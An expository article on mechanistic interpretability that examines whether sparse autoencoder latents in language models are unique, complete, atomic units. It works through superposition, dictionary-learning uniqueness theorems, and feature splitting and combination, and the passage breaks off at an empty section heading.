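# Are the features found in language models atomic?

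## What would make a feature an atom?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes the next word from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by breaking its activations into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Since 2023 a common tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Many directions are easy to label, such as one that responds to Arabic script and another that responds to DNA sequences. Some researchers think the directions approximate a fixed set of indivisible units, or atoms, from which the model builds its representations. Others think they are mixtures, and that changing the number of directions or the training text would yield different ones.

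*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small in which one learned unit responded to Albert Einstein. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, split that unit into parts with labels such as "science and scientists", "famous people" and "German". The model may have no unit for Einstein, only a blend of more general properties. Or it may have one that overlaps with the units for science and Germany because Einstein was a German-born scientist. The labels don't show which interpretation is right. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" also fit Max Planck, so if the model can tell the two men apart, its activations must contain something more. That could be further general properties (the decomposition also included "words starting with a capital E") or a component specific to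 Einstein.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small it has 768 numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

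$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention step has added its output. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Anything that an early layer passes to a later one travels inside this sum, which is why so many attempts to find a model's units start from the residual stream.

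The obvious candidates for those units were single neurons, the individual coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. A property could also be present in the model without having its own neuron. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated one direction the study found. Yet the study found only one neuron with any Arabic script among its twenty strongest examples, and only one of those twenty contained it. The direction drew on at least 27 neurons. There is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, because no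 operation there acts on them one at a time.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. (A feature, here, is a property that the model is supposed to represent, such as "the text is in Arabic".) Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example. Take two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise, and store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second. The reading fails only when both are present, since they then cancel to zero, and this happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that the reading recovers is

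$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. A purely linear reading of $h$ never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

Their next example puts three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, a simple nonlinear readout recovers it exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent most of the time, so few features interfere with one another on any one input. Methods that try to undo superposition also assume sparsity.

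However, a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause by analysing a single neuron that can only be on or off, with four equally common features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to design networks whose neurons each respond to one feature, and turned to decomposing ordinary networks after training.

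### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a list of $m$ numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$. In the notation of Leask and colleagues:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ removes negative values; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces them with zero. Each of the $m$ entries of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. Column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

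$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many latents. In the original design, $S$ is the sum of the latents' activation values, and every decoder direction has a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could halve all the activation values and double the decoder directions' lengths, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. A later variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activation values on each input.

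Researchers choose two settings that matter throughout the dispute. Dictionary size, $m$, is the number of directions available across all inputs. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 for their 512 neurons, and Leask and colleagues tried 768 to 98,304 for GPT-2 Small. Sparsity limits how many of those directions combine on a single input. Researchers either set this number directly as $k$ or control it indirectly through $\lambda$ and report the average number of active latents, L0. A higher $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The loss contains no term for whether a latent makes sense to a person or for what later layers do with the direction, so latents have either property only if sparse reconstruction happens to produce it.

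### Latents, features and matches

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the SAE learns and for what the model represents. This makes the question of atoms impossible to state clearly, because it asks how the two relate. Leask and colleagues distinguish them in their glossary, and an example from Bricken and colleagues shows the difference in practice. The Arabic-script latent they studied failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. A person would count "Arabic script" as one feature, but the dictionary covers it with several latents. The model may really treat the prefix separately, or the SAE's division may be arbitrary.

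To find out whether two dictionaries contain the same latent, researchers usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically score within about 0.04 of zero, so even a moderate score is unlikely to be chance. Leask and colleagues took the highest score between a latent and any latent in the other dictionary, and counted scores above 0.7 as a match. For a second set of SAEs, trained on Google's Gemma 2, they lowered the bar to 0.4 after looking at the data. One can also compare when the latents fire, as Bricken and colleagues did. The two measures largely agree for similar directions in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

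The usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for matching two latents is lenient, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular atoms of equal length, their sum $a + b$ has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so it counts as a match for either. A match at this level therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that they are the same atom or that either is an atom.

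Stricter ways of counting matches between dictionaries help somewhat. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), the most developed recent case for atoms, pairs latents one to one, so a single broad latent cannot be matched with many others. It also reports a version that keeps a pair only if neither latent has another candidate partner. This version discards an even blend of $a$ and $b$ if the other dictionary contains both, because the blend then has two candidates.

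### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs presuppose that features are directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and Peng and colleagues write it as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's representation of a text $x$ (the earlier equations used $f$ for the SAE's latents), $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the text. In their example, the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" would have nonzero strengths for tennis, each of the two players, an event in England and a decisive victory, and zero for nearly all other features.

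*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, and the survey lists several candidates, such as circular representations of the days of the week. The weak form is close to unfalsifiable, since finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't contradict it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) words the strong form as "all or the vast majority" of features, which is easier to defend but harder to test, because testing it requires a way to count features.

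Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how a researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the same kind of classifier distinguished "my piece" from "your piece". The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms that the first researchers had not thought to use.

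Even the strong form does not by itself imply that features are atoms. "Science", "physics" and "quantum physics" could each have a direction, and so could every shade in between, with no fixed list. Peng and colleagues therefore also assume that there is a finite list of $M$ directions, that at most $K$ of them are active on any one input, that their strengths are never negative, and that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. To believe in atoms is to believe something like all of these conditions together, and evidence that many features are linear supports only part of that belief.

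### Four tests for a unit

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no other set is equally good, complete if no necessary feature is missing, and atomic if none of its units divides into smaller components. Uniqueness and completeness apply to a whole dictionary and atomicity to each unit in it, so a claim that "SAEs find the true features" can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

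The coordinates of the residual stream are complete as a set but not unique. Any activation is exactly the sum of its 768 coordinates, but the same is true after any rotation. Small SAEs tend to have the opposite fault, with latents that are stable but miss some features. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found some latents that were nearly identical in both, including one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99. These latents did not depend on which of the two sizes was used. But the smaller dictionary was incomplete. It had no close match for the larger one's latent for the phrase "make sure", as its closest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where that latent was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one.

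Stability does not guarantee atomicity either. Peng and colleagues note that if two atoms always occur together in the training text, no method can separate them using that text. Every SAE, whatever its size or random starting point, could then learn the same combined latent, so dictionaries could agree perfectly on a feature that is not an atom.

Later arguments need a fourth test, which is whether the model's own computation uses the unit. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain the statistical structure of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. It warns that decomposing activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility in 2023. They checked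 their Arabic latent by subtracting its contribution from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. They also avoided some stronger decomposition methods because these might extract features that the model itself cannot use.

Passing this fourth test is little evidence that a feature passes the other three. If subtracting an "Einstein" direction makes the model worse at physics trivia, the model uses that direction, but it would also get worse if the direction were a sum of three smaller ones, all of which it uses. Shi and colleagues likewise treat recovering a direction and showing that a network uses it as separate claims, each with its own evidence.

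### Two meanings of "mixture"

Critics of atoms often call SAE latents mixtures, and the word covers two different charges. One is geometric. The latent's decoder direction is a sum of simpler directions, as in

$$d = \alpha\, a_{\text{scientist}} + \beta\, a_{\text{German}} + \gamma\, a_{\text{famous}}.$$

Peng and colleagues call such a latent a molecule; a plainer term is "composed latent". In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, they found one that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, and the Transformers films and toys. They could write its direction as a combination of directions from a much larger dictionary, which represented these subjects separately.

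The other objection is that the latent summarises what tends to occur together in text. Suppose every recipe in a corpus ends with the same copyright notice. An SAE could use one fewer active latent by learning a single direction for both, even if the model processes the two by entirely separate routes. That latent would be a poor description of the model, although it would describe the corpus accurately.

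Sums and statistical summaries often go together, because co-occurrence is one reason composed latents form. When two atoms are heavily correlated, merging them uses fewer dictionary entries and fewer active latents. But Leask and colleagues cite earlier predictions that sparsity pressure can produce composed latents even from independent features. Researchers can detect a sum by comparing a latent's direction with simpler directions, if those are available. To detect a statistical summary, they need to test the latent on different text or intervene on the model.

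This distinction makes the Einstein case look less decisive. Suppose the model has an Einstein atom, $a_E$, and a separate scientist atom, $a_S$, and both are active whenever Einstein comes up. The activation then contains $a_E + a_S$. An SAE trained to be sparse can cover both with one active latent in the direction of the sum, instead of two. Anyone who later decomposes that latent will find "scientist" inside it and correctly conclude that the latent is composed, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has no unit for Einstein.

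### The conjecture of 2023

The hope that SAEs might reach the atoms dates from the same Anthropic study. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on one small transformer and found that a single latent in a small dictionary could be replaced by several in a larger one. With 512 latents, one covered base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 many more. Bricken and colleagues proposed that the latents were not arbitrary, and that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" given an unlimited dictionary. These "true features" would come in tight clusters of similar directions, and a dictionary too small to hold them all would return broader latents that represent roughly the same things.

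If this was right, researchers did not need to know the correct number of latents in advance, because a small dictionary would summarize a large one. Bricken and colleagues presented the idea as a conjecture. They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the similar features they found in separately trained models pointed towards the first view.

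If the conjecture is true, features would pass two of the four tests, uniqueness and completeness, in the limit. It implies less about atomicity, because a "true feature" could be very specific. Dictionary size is also not enough on its own, because a dictionary with one latent for every activation vector in the training data could rebuild each vector with a single active latent without decomposing anything. Peng and colleagues' 2026 version therefore adds a sparsity requirement. If a researcher sets the sparsity appropriately, larger dictionaries should recover more of the atoms, starting with those most common in the text. Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no single dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist.

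## When is there only one sparse decomposition?

Whether a set of atoms can be unique is partly a question of linear algebra. If a dictionary has more directions than it needs to span the space, every activation has infinitely many exact decompositions, and only a further rule such as sparsity could single one out. Signal processing researchers worked out when sparsity does this for images and sound years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Both sides of the dispute about atoms now use their theorems.

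### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues' example of three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, is small enough to work through by hand. The directions can be

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \qquad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The point $(1, \sqrt3)$ equals $2a_1 + 2a_2$. It also equals $3a_1 + 3a_2 + a_3$, and it equals $-2a_3$. Because the three vectors sum to zero, raising all three coefficients by the same amount changes nothing, so every exact decomposition has the form

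$$(2+t)\,a_1 + (2+t)\,a_2 + t\,a_3$$

for some number $t$. A standard SAE doesn't allow negative coefficients, so $t$ must be at least zero, and the sparsest choice is $t = 0$, with two active directions. If negative coefficients are allowed, $t = -2$ removes $a_1$ and $a_2$ and leaves a single active direction. Each rule gives one sparsest answer, but the two answers have no direction in common.

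Whether negative coefficients are allowed can also decide whether there is only one sparsest decomposition. The point $(0, \sqrt3)$ equals $a_1 + 2a_2$, $a_2 - a_3$ and $-a_1 - 2a_3$, which tie because each uses two directions. Only $a_1 + 2a_2$ has no negative coefficient, so requiring nonnegative coefficients breaks the tie.

### When the dictionary is known

Suppose a researcher already knows the directions and wants only the coefficients. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a criterion based on the spark of a dictionary. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, adds up to zero. If a decomposition has fewer active directions than half the spark, no other decomposition is as sparse.

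Subtracting one decomposition of an activation from a different one gives a combination of directions that adds up to zero, so it involves at least as many directions as the spark. These directions all come from the two decompositions, which must therefore have at least that many between them. If one has fewer directions than half the spark, the other must have more than half.

In the plane, any two of the three vectors are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only decompositions with one active direction. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, so a decomposition with up to 384 active directions would be unique. SAEs normally use far fewer than 384, but their learned directions are not random, and computing the spark of those directions would mean searching through an enormous number of subsets.

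Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, is much cheaper to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. The spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so a decomposition with $k$ active directions is the sparsest if

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

This test is too strict for SAEs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The SAE had 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 latents active at a time. The test guarantees a unique decomposition with 40 active latents only if the coherence is below 0.013. But any arrangement of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.033, so the test can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active latents.

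Both criteria also concern exact decompositions, and an SAE's reconstruction is never exact. The restricted isometry property deals with near misses. A dictionary $D$ has it at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse list of coefficients $z$. To compare two codes with $k$ active latents each, the property has to hold for up to $2k$ nonzero entries, since that is how many their difference can have. Peng and colleagues use only the lower half, in the form $\lVert Dz \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert z \rVert$. If two codes give reconstructions a distance $e$ apart, the codes themselves then differ by at most $e/\gamma$.

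Similar directions make $\gamma$ small. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, $\gamma$ is at most about 0.32, so a small reconstruction error can become an error three times as large in the code. If features come in tight clusters, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the data may determine which cluster is active much more reliably than which feature within the cluster is active.

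### When the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to find the directions as well as the coefficients. *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proved that data can determine a dictionary of directions, apart from their order and scale, if the coefficients are sparse enough and the examples are numerous and varied enough.

If each input has only one active direction, every input lies on one of $m$ lines, and any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds each input from one direction must have a direction along each of those lines. With two active directions, the inputs lie on planes, and a direction $a$ is the line where two planes meet, for example the plane of $a$ and $b$ and the plane of $a$ and $c$. So the data has to include $a$ paired with different directions. If $a$ only ever occurs with $b$, there is just one plane, and any two independent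 directions within it rebuild the inputs equally well.

Aharon and colleagues required examples of every possible combination of $k$ directions, and they also placed conditions on the rival dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the rival. It is enough that the original dictionary gives different results for any two different $k$-sparse codes. For randomly drawn codes, $k+1$ examples of each combination suffice, or

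$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

in all. For the Pythia SAE, the number of combinations alone is about $3 \times 10^{96}$, and Nelson and colleagues trained it on 512 million activations.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) greatly reduced the number of combinations needed and extended the result to noisy data. Roughly, each direction must belong to a set of combinations that share only that direction. If 4,096 directions are arranged in a 64-by-64 grid and 64 are active at a time, the 128 combinations given by the rows and columns are enough. Each combination still needs an astronomical number of examples, because the proof allows for a rival dictionary that spreads the examples of one combination over all of the rival's combinations. Training is unlikely to produce such a dictionary, so these sample counts are weaker evidence against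 uniqueness than they seem.

One of their examples uses five perpendicular directions, $e_1$ to $e_5$, and a sixth, $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. The six are arranged in a ring, and each input combines two neighbours. With enough inputs, no other dictionary of six directions can rebuild them all with two active at a time, even though $v$ is a sum of three of the others. Without $v$, the other five directions still rebuild every input exactly, but inputs that used $v$ need three active directions. Whether $v$ counts as a unit or a composite therefore depends on whether we prefer fewer active directions or a smaller dictionary. The same could be true of an Einstein latent whose direction is a sum of "scientist", "German" and "famous".

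### Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem

Earlier theorems mostly fixed the size and sparsity of the rival dictionary in advance. Peng and colleagues let both vary. They write their version of the linear representation hypothesis as $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the $M$ atoms and $z(x)$ contains their non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. To make the strengths recoverable from the sum, they require $A$ to satisfy the lower isometry condition for $2K$ active directions. They also assume that $z$ is "rich", meaning that for every set of $K$ atoms, the strengths on inputs using only those atoms vary too much to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional slices. For example, $z$ would not be rich if the strengths of two atoms were always in a ratio of two to one.

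Let $B, u$ be another dictionary that also describes the representation exactly, so that $f(x) = Bu(x)$ for every input. It has $M'$ directions, at most $K'$ of them active, and satisfies its own isometry condition. Theorem 1 then gives

$$K' \ge K,$$

$$M' = M \text{ and } K' = K \;\Rightarrow\; (B, u) = (A, z) \text{ up to reordering},$$

$$M' < M \;\Rightarrow\; K' \ge 2K.$$

The theorem implies that no exact description uses fewer active units than the atoms do, and that a dictionary with even one fewer direction must use at least twice as many active units on some input. It does not rule out dictionaries that have both more directions and more active units.

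The doubling applies to the worst input, whereas L0 is an average, so a small increase in L0 is compatible with the theorem. Suppose there are three atoms, one active at a time, and the third lies halfway between the other two. Without the third, its inputs need two active directions, while all other inputs still need one. If the third atom is rarely active, L0 barely increases.

The proof relies on the rival having only finitely many sets of $K'$ directions. For any $K$ atoms, each input that uses only those atoms must lie in the span of one of these sets. If every set covered only a slice of the possible strengths, finitely many slices would contain all the inputs, which contradicts richness. So one set of $K'$ rival directions must span everything that the $K$ atoms span, which means $K'$ is at least $K$.

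If the rival has the same size and sparsity, these spans are equal. Two groups of $K$ atoms that share only $a_i$ have spans that meet in the line through $a_i$, and the matching rival spans meet in the line through a single rival direction, so the two lines are the same. Since both directions have length one and strengths can't be negative, $a_i$ and the rival direction are the same vector.

The proof for smaller dictionaries assumes that $K'$ is less than $2K$ and links each atom to the rival directions that rebuild it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is independent, so it links to at least as many rival directions as it has atoms. Any group of up to $K$ atoms fits inside one set of $K'$ rival directions, so it links to at most $2K - 1$. Peng and colleagues prove that these two conditions allow every atom to be paired with a different rival direction. The rival therefore has at least $M$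 directions, and a dictionary with fewer must have $K' \geq 2K$. The team used AI to complete the proofs and checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The theorem assumes an exact, sparse and rich dictionary and doesn't apply to a model without one, so none of this is evidence that language models have atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could even take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis. They also prove a related bound for atoms in generic positions, which depends more on how many fewer units the dictionary has than there are atoms than on $K$. In 768 dimensions, an exact dictionary one tenth smaller than the list of atoms would need at least 78 active units on some input. An SAE much smaller than the true list therefore can't be both exact and very sparse, and they need a separate "recovery principle"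 to connect such SAEs to atoms.

### One dictionary, two encoders

Even complete agreement on the directions does not guarantee agreement about which of them are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that uses certain directions has an equally accurate competitor with different active latents. With two latents active at a time, their construction fits in a plane. Take $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$, and add

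$$d_3 = \frac{(2,1)}{\sqrt5}, \qquad d_4 = \frac{(1,2)}{\sqrt5}.$$

The point $(3,3)$ equals both $3e_1 + 3e_2$ and $\sqrt5\,d_3 + \sqrt5\,d_4$. These decompositions are exact and share no latents. If negative coefficients are allowed, either pair can reconstruct every point in the plane, so one encoder could always use $e_1$ and $e_2$ while another always uses $d_3$ and $d_4$.

This dictionary is an extreme case. In the general construction, all the directions, perhaps thousands of them, lie in a subspace of $k$ dimensions. An SAE with such a dictionary would reconstruct real activations badly. The theorem is a reason to compare latents as well as directions when testing whether two SAEs agree, but it doesn't show how often trained SAEs disagree.

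To find conditions under which they must agree, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property so that it covers only combinations found in the data. Let $S$ be the set of latents active on at least one of two randomly drawn inputs. The dictionary has the *approximate* restricted isometry property at level $\delta$ if, for almost every such pair of inputs, the inequality above holds for all coefficients on $S$. When it holds with $\delta$ below 1, the spans of the two active sets overlap only in the span of the latents they share.

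The plane example shows that isometry alone isn't enough. The encoder that always uses $e_1$ and $e_2$ satisfies the condition perfectly, and the one that always uses $d_3$ and $d_4$ satisfies it at $\delta = 0.8$. They can still disagree because each encoder always uses its two latents together. Nelson and colleagues therefore also require that, for each latent, there are two inputs that share that latent and no other. They add conditions on the variety of the strengths and on the reconstruction error. Two SAEs that meet all of these conditions must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

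After their paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean with the help of an AI model and found that their original assumption about variety was too weak. The corrected assumption requires the strengths on each active set to fill a region with nonzero volume. This fails if $k$ active latents together describe something with fewer than $k$ degrees of freedom. Nelson and colleagues regard such cases as pathological, but they may not be so unusual in language models. For example, if a model represents the days of the week as a circle, an SAE might use several latents to describe a single angle.

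### Parents and children

Hierarchies break uniqueness in a milder way. Suppose that $a_1$ is the direction for "animal" and $a_2$ the direction for "dog", and that "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

With $z_1 = 2$, $z_2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the coefficients become 2.5 and 1, and the child's direction becomes $a_2 - 0.5a_1$. The sum is still $2a_1 + a_2$. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions. The parent and child are each active on the same inputs as before. The parent's direction is unchanged, although its strength is not. But each value of $\lambda$ gives a different possible direction for the child.

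Theorem 1 does not apply here because its richness condition fails when no input contains "dog" without "animal". On an input with "dog" alone, the new description would have to activate "animal" at strength $\lambda z_2$, so it would need an extra active unit.

This can greatly reduce measured agreement. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular, the child's new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old one at $\lambda = 0.5$, but only 0.45 at $\lambda = 2$. At the usual threshold of 0.7, two SAEs could have dog latents that fire on exactly the same inputs and still fail to match. Comparing when latents fire avoids this problem.

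The training loss doesn't reliably select the original direction either. For a Top-k SAE, the loss is the same for every $\lambda$. The original sparsity penalty, on the sum of the activation values, does depend on $\lambda$. For the same input, again with $a_1$ and $a_2$ perpendicular and every direction rescaled to length one, that sum is 3 for the original description and about 3.6 at $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = -1$, which is possible when the parent is at least as strong as the child, the child's direction becomes $a_1 + a_2$ and the sum falls to about 2.4, so the penalty favours a composed latent over the two atoms.

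### Which conditions real activations are likely to meet

Isometry is probably the closest to holding for most latents. Nelson and colleagues measure it by how far the eigenvalues of $D_S^{\mathsf T} D_S$, the table of dot products between the directions in $S$, are from 1 on average:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2.$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. Perpendicular directions score zero, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions score about 0.10. The Top-k SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so latents that respond to the same input overlap moderately more than random directions do. But the score is an average, and the theorem depends on the worst case. One exact dependence among 80 directions would violate the condition but add only about 0.01 to the score. For speed, Nelson and colleagues used the 80 strongest latents on a single input instead of the union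 of the latents from two inputs.

Opposite directions are a likely source of violations. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that SAEs without negative coefficients often learn both a direction and its near-opposite. If one input uses $d$ and another uses $-d$, the union contains both, and they are linearly dependent. Opposite directions also conflict with Peng and colleagues' assumptions about the atoms themselves. If a model stores praise and criticism at opposite ends of one line, representing them with non-negative strengths requires two atoms, $a$ and $-a$, but the isometry condition does not allow both.

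The Top-k SAE's reconstruction error is much too large for Nelson and colleagues' guarantee to apply. With 40 active latents and activations scaled to length one, the guarantee holds only if the error is less than 1% of the activation's length, even under perfect isometry. The SAE's mean squared error of 0.166 corresponds to about 41%. However, the bound is conservative. In one experiment on synthetic data, an improved SAE had an error of about 3%, which is still too large for the guarantee, but its repeated runs agreed almost perfectly.

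Full richness, which requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur, is the least plausible condition. A word can't begin with both "a" and "b", and no text is about jazz without being about music. Nelson and colleagues' weaker requirement allows for incompatible features, but a strict hierarchy still violates it, because any two inputs about jazz also share "music". Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 apparent parent-child pairs, including "music" and "jazz", from one dictionary of 131,072 latents, so such violations are probably not rare.

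## Why do features split and combine as the dictionary grows?

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that three latents had replaced their single base64 latent. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the examples that activated it most strongly and found ASCII text, the plain letters and symbols of English.

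The split between letters and digits matters for the model's predictions. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so one digit token never directly follows another. Accordingly, the digit latent gave digits a much lower score as the next token.

In mathematical and scientific text, some latents seemed to split and merge at the same time to form the latents in the next dictionary. Merging fits less easily with the idea that a small dictionary summarises a larger one, because a narrow latent in the larger dictionary with two broad parents in the smaller one may simply be a combination of them.

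### Nine latents instead of six

Leask and colleagues illustrate combination with coloured shapes. In their example, a model has one direction for each of three colours and three shapes, and every input is a single coloured shape. Six latents are enough to represent these inputs, with two active on each. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one for each pair, such as "blue square", so that only one is active on each input.

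The saving under the original sparsity penalty, the sum of the activation values, is easy to work out. Let the directions be perpendicular and of length one, with each feature present at strength one. Separate latents for "blue" and "square" cost 2. A single latent must also have length one, so its direction $d$ and activation value $f$ are

$$d = \frac{a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad f = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41.$$

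The combined latent gives the same reconstruction with a 29% lower penalty. A Top-k SAE has no such penalty, but the combined latent frees one of its $k$ places for another latent. Neither benefit requires blue things to be square more often than chance.

Representing four attributes with ten values each takes 40 latents if each value has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. This suggests that composed latents should become more common as dictionaries grow, starting with the most frequent combinations. Peng and colleagues argue nearly the reverse, that composed latents in small dictionaries split into separate latents in larger ones.

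The example also depends on the atoms having fixed strengths. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem shows that if the strengths vary freely, no exact description can use fewer active units than the atoms do. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the "blue square" latent fits best by supplying 1.5 of each, which misses a tenth of the activation's squared length. Whether the combination is still worthwhile depends on the weight of the penalty.

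With a hierarchy, combining can save dictionary space as well. Suppose "punctuation mark" is active whenever "comma", "period" or "question mark" is, and never otherwise. If each of the four features has its own latent, two latents are active for each mark. Three composed latents, one for each mark, cover the same inputs with only one active. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that each specific latent then contains the general direction, but no latent represents it on its own. Splitting and combining are often the same event. In this example, the comma latent fires on fewer inputs than a punctuation latent would, and its direction is the sum of the "punctuation mark" and "comma" directions.

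### Moving latents between dictionaries

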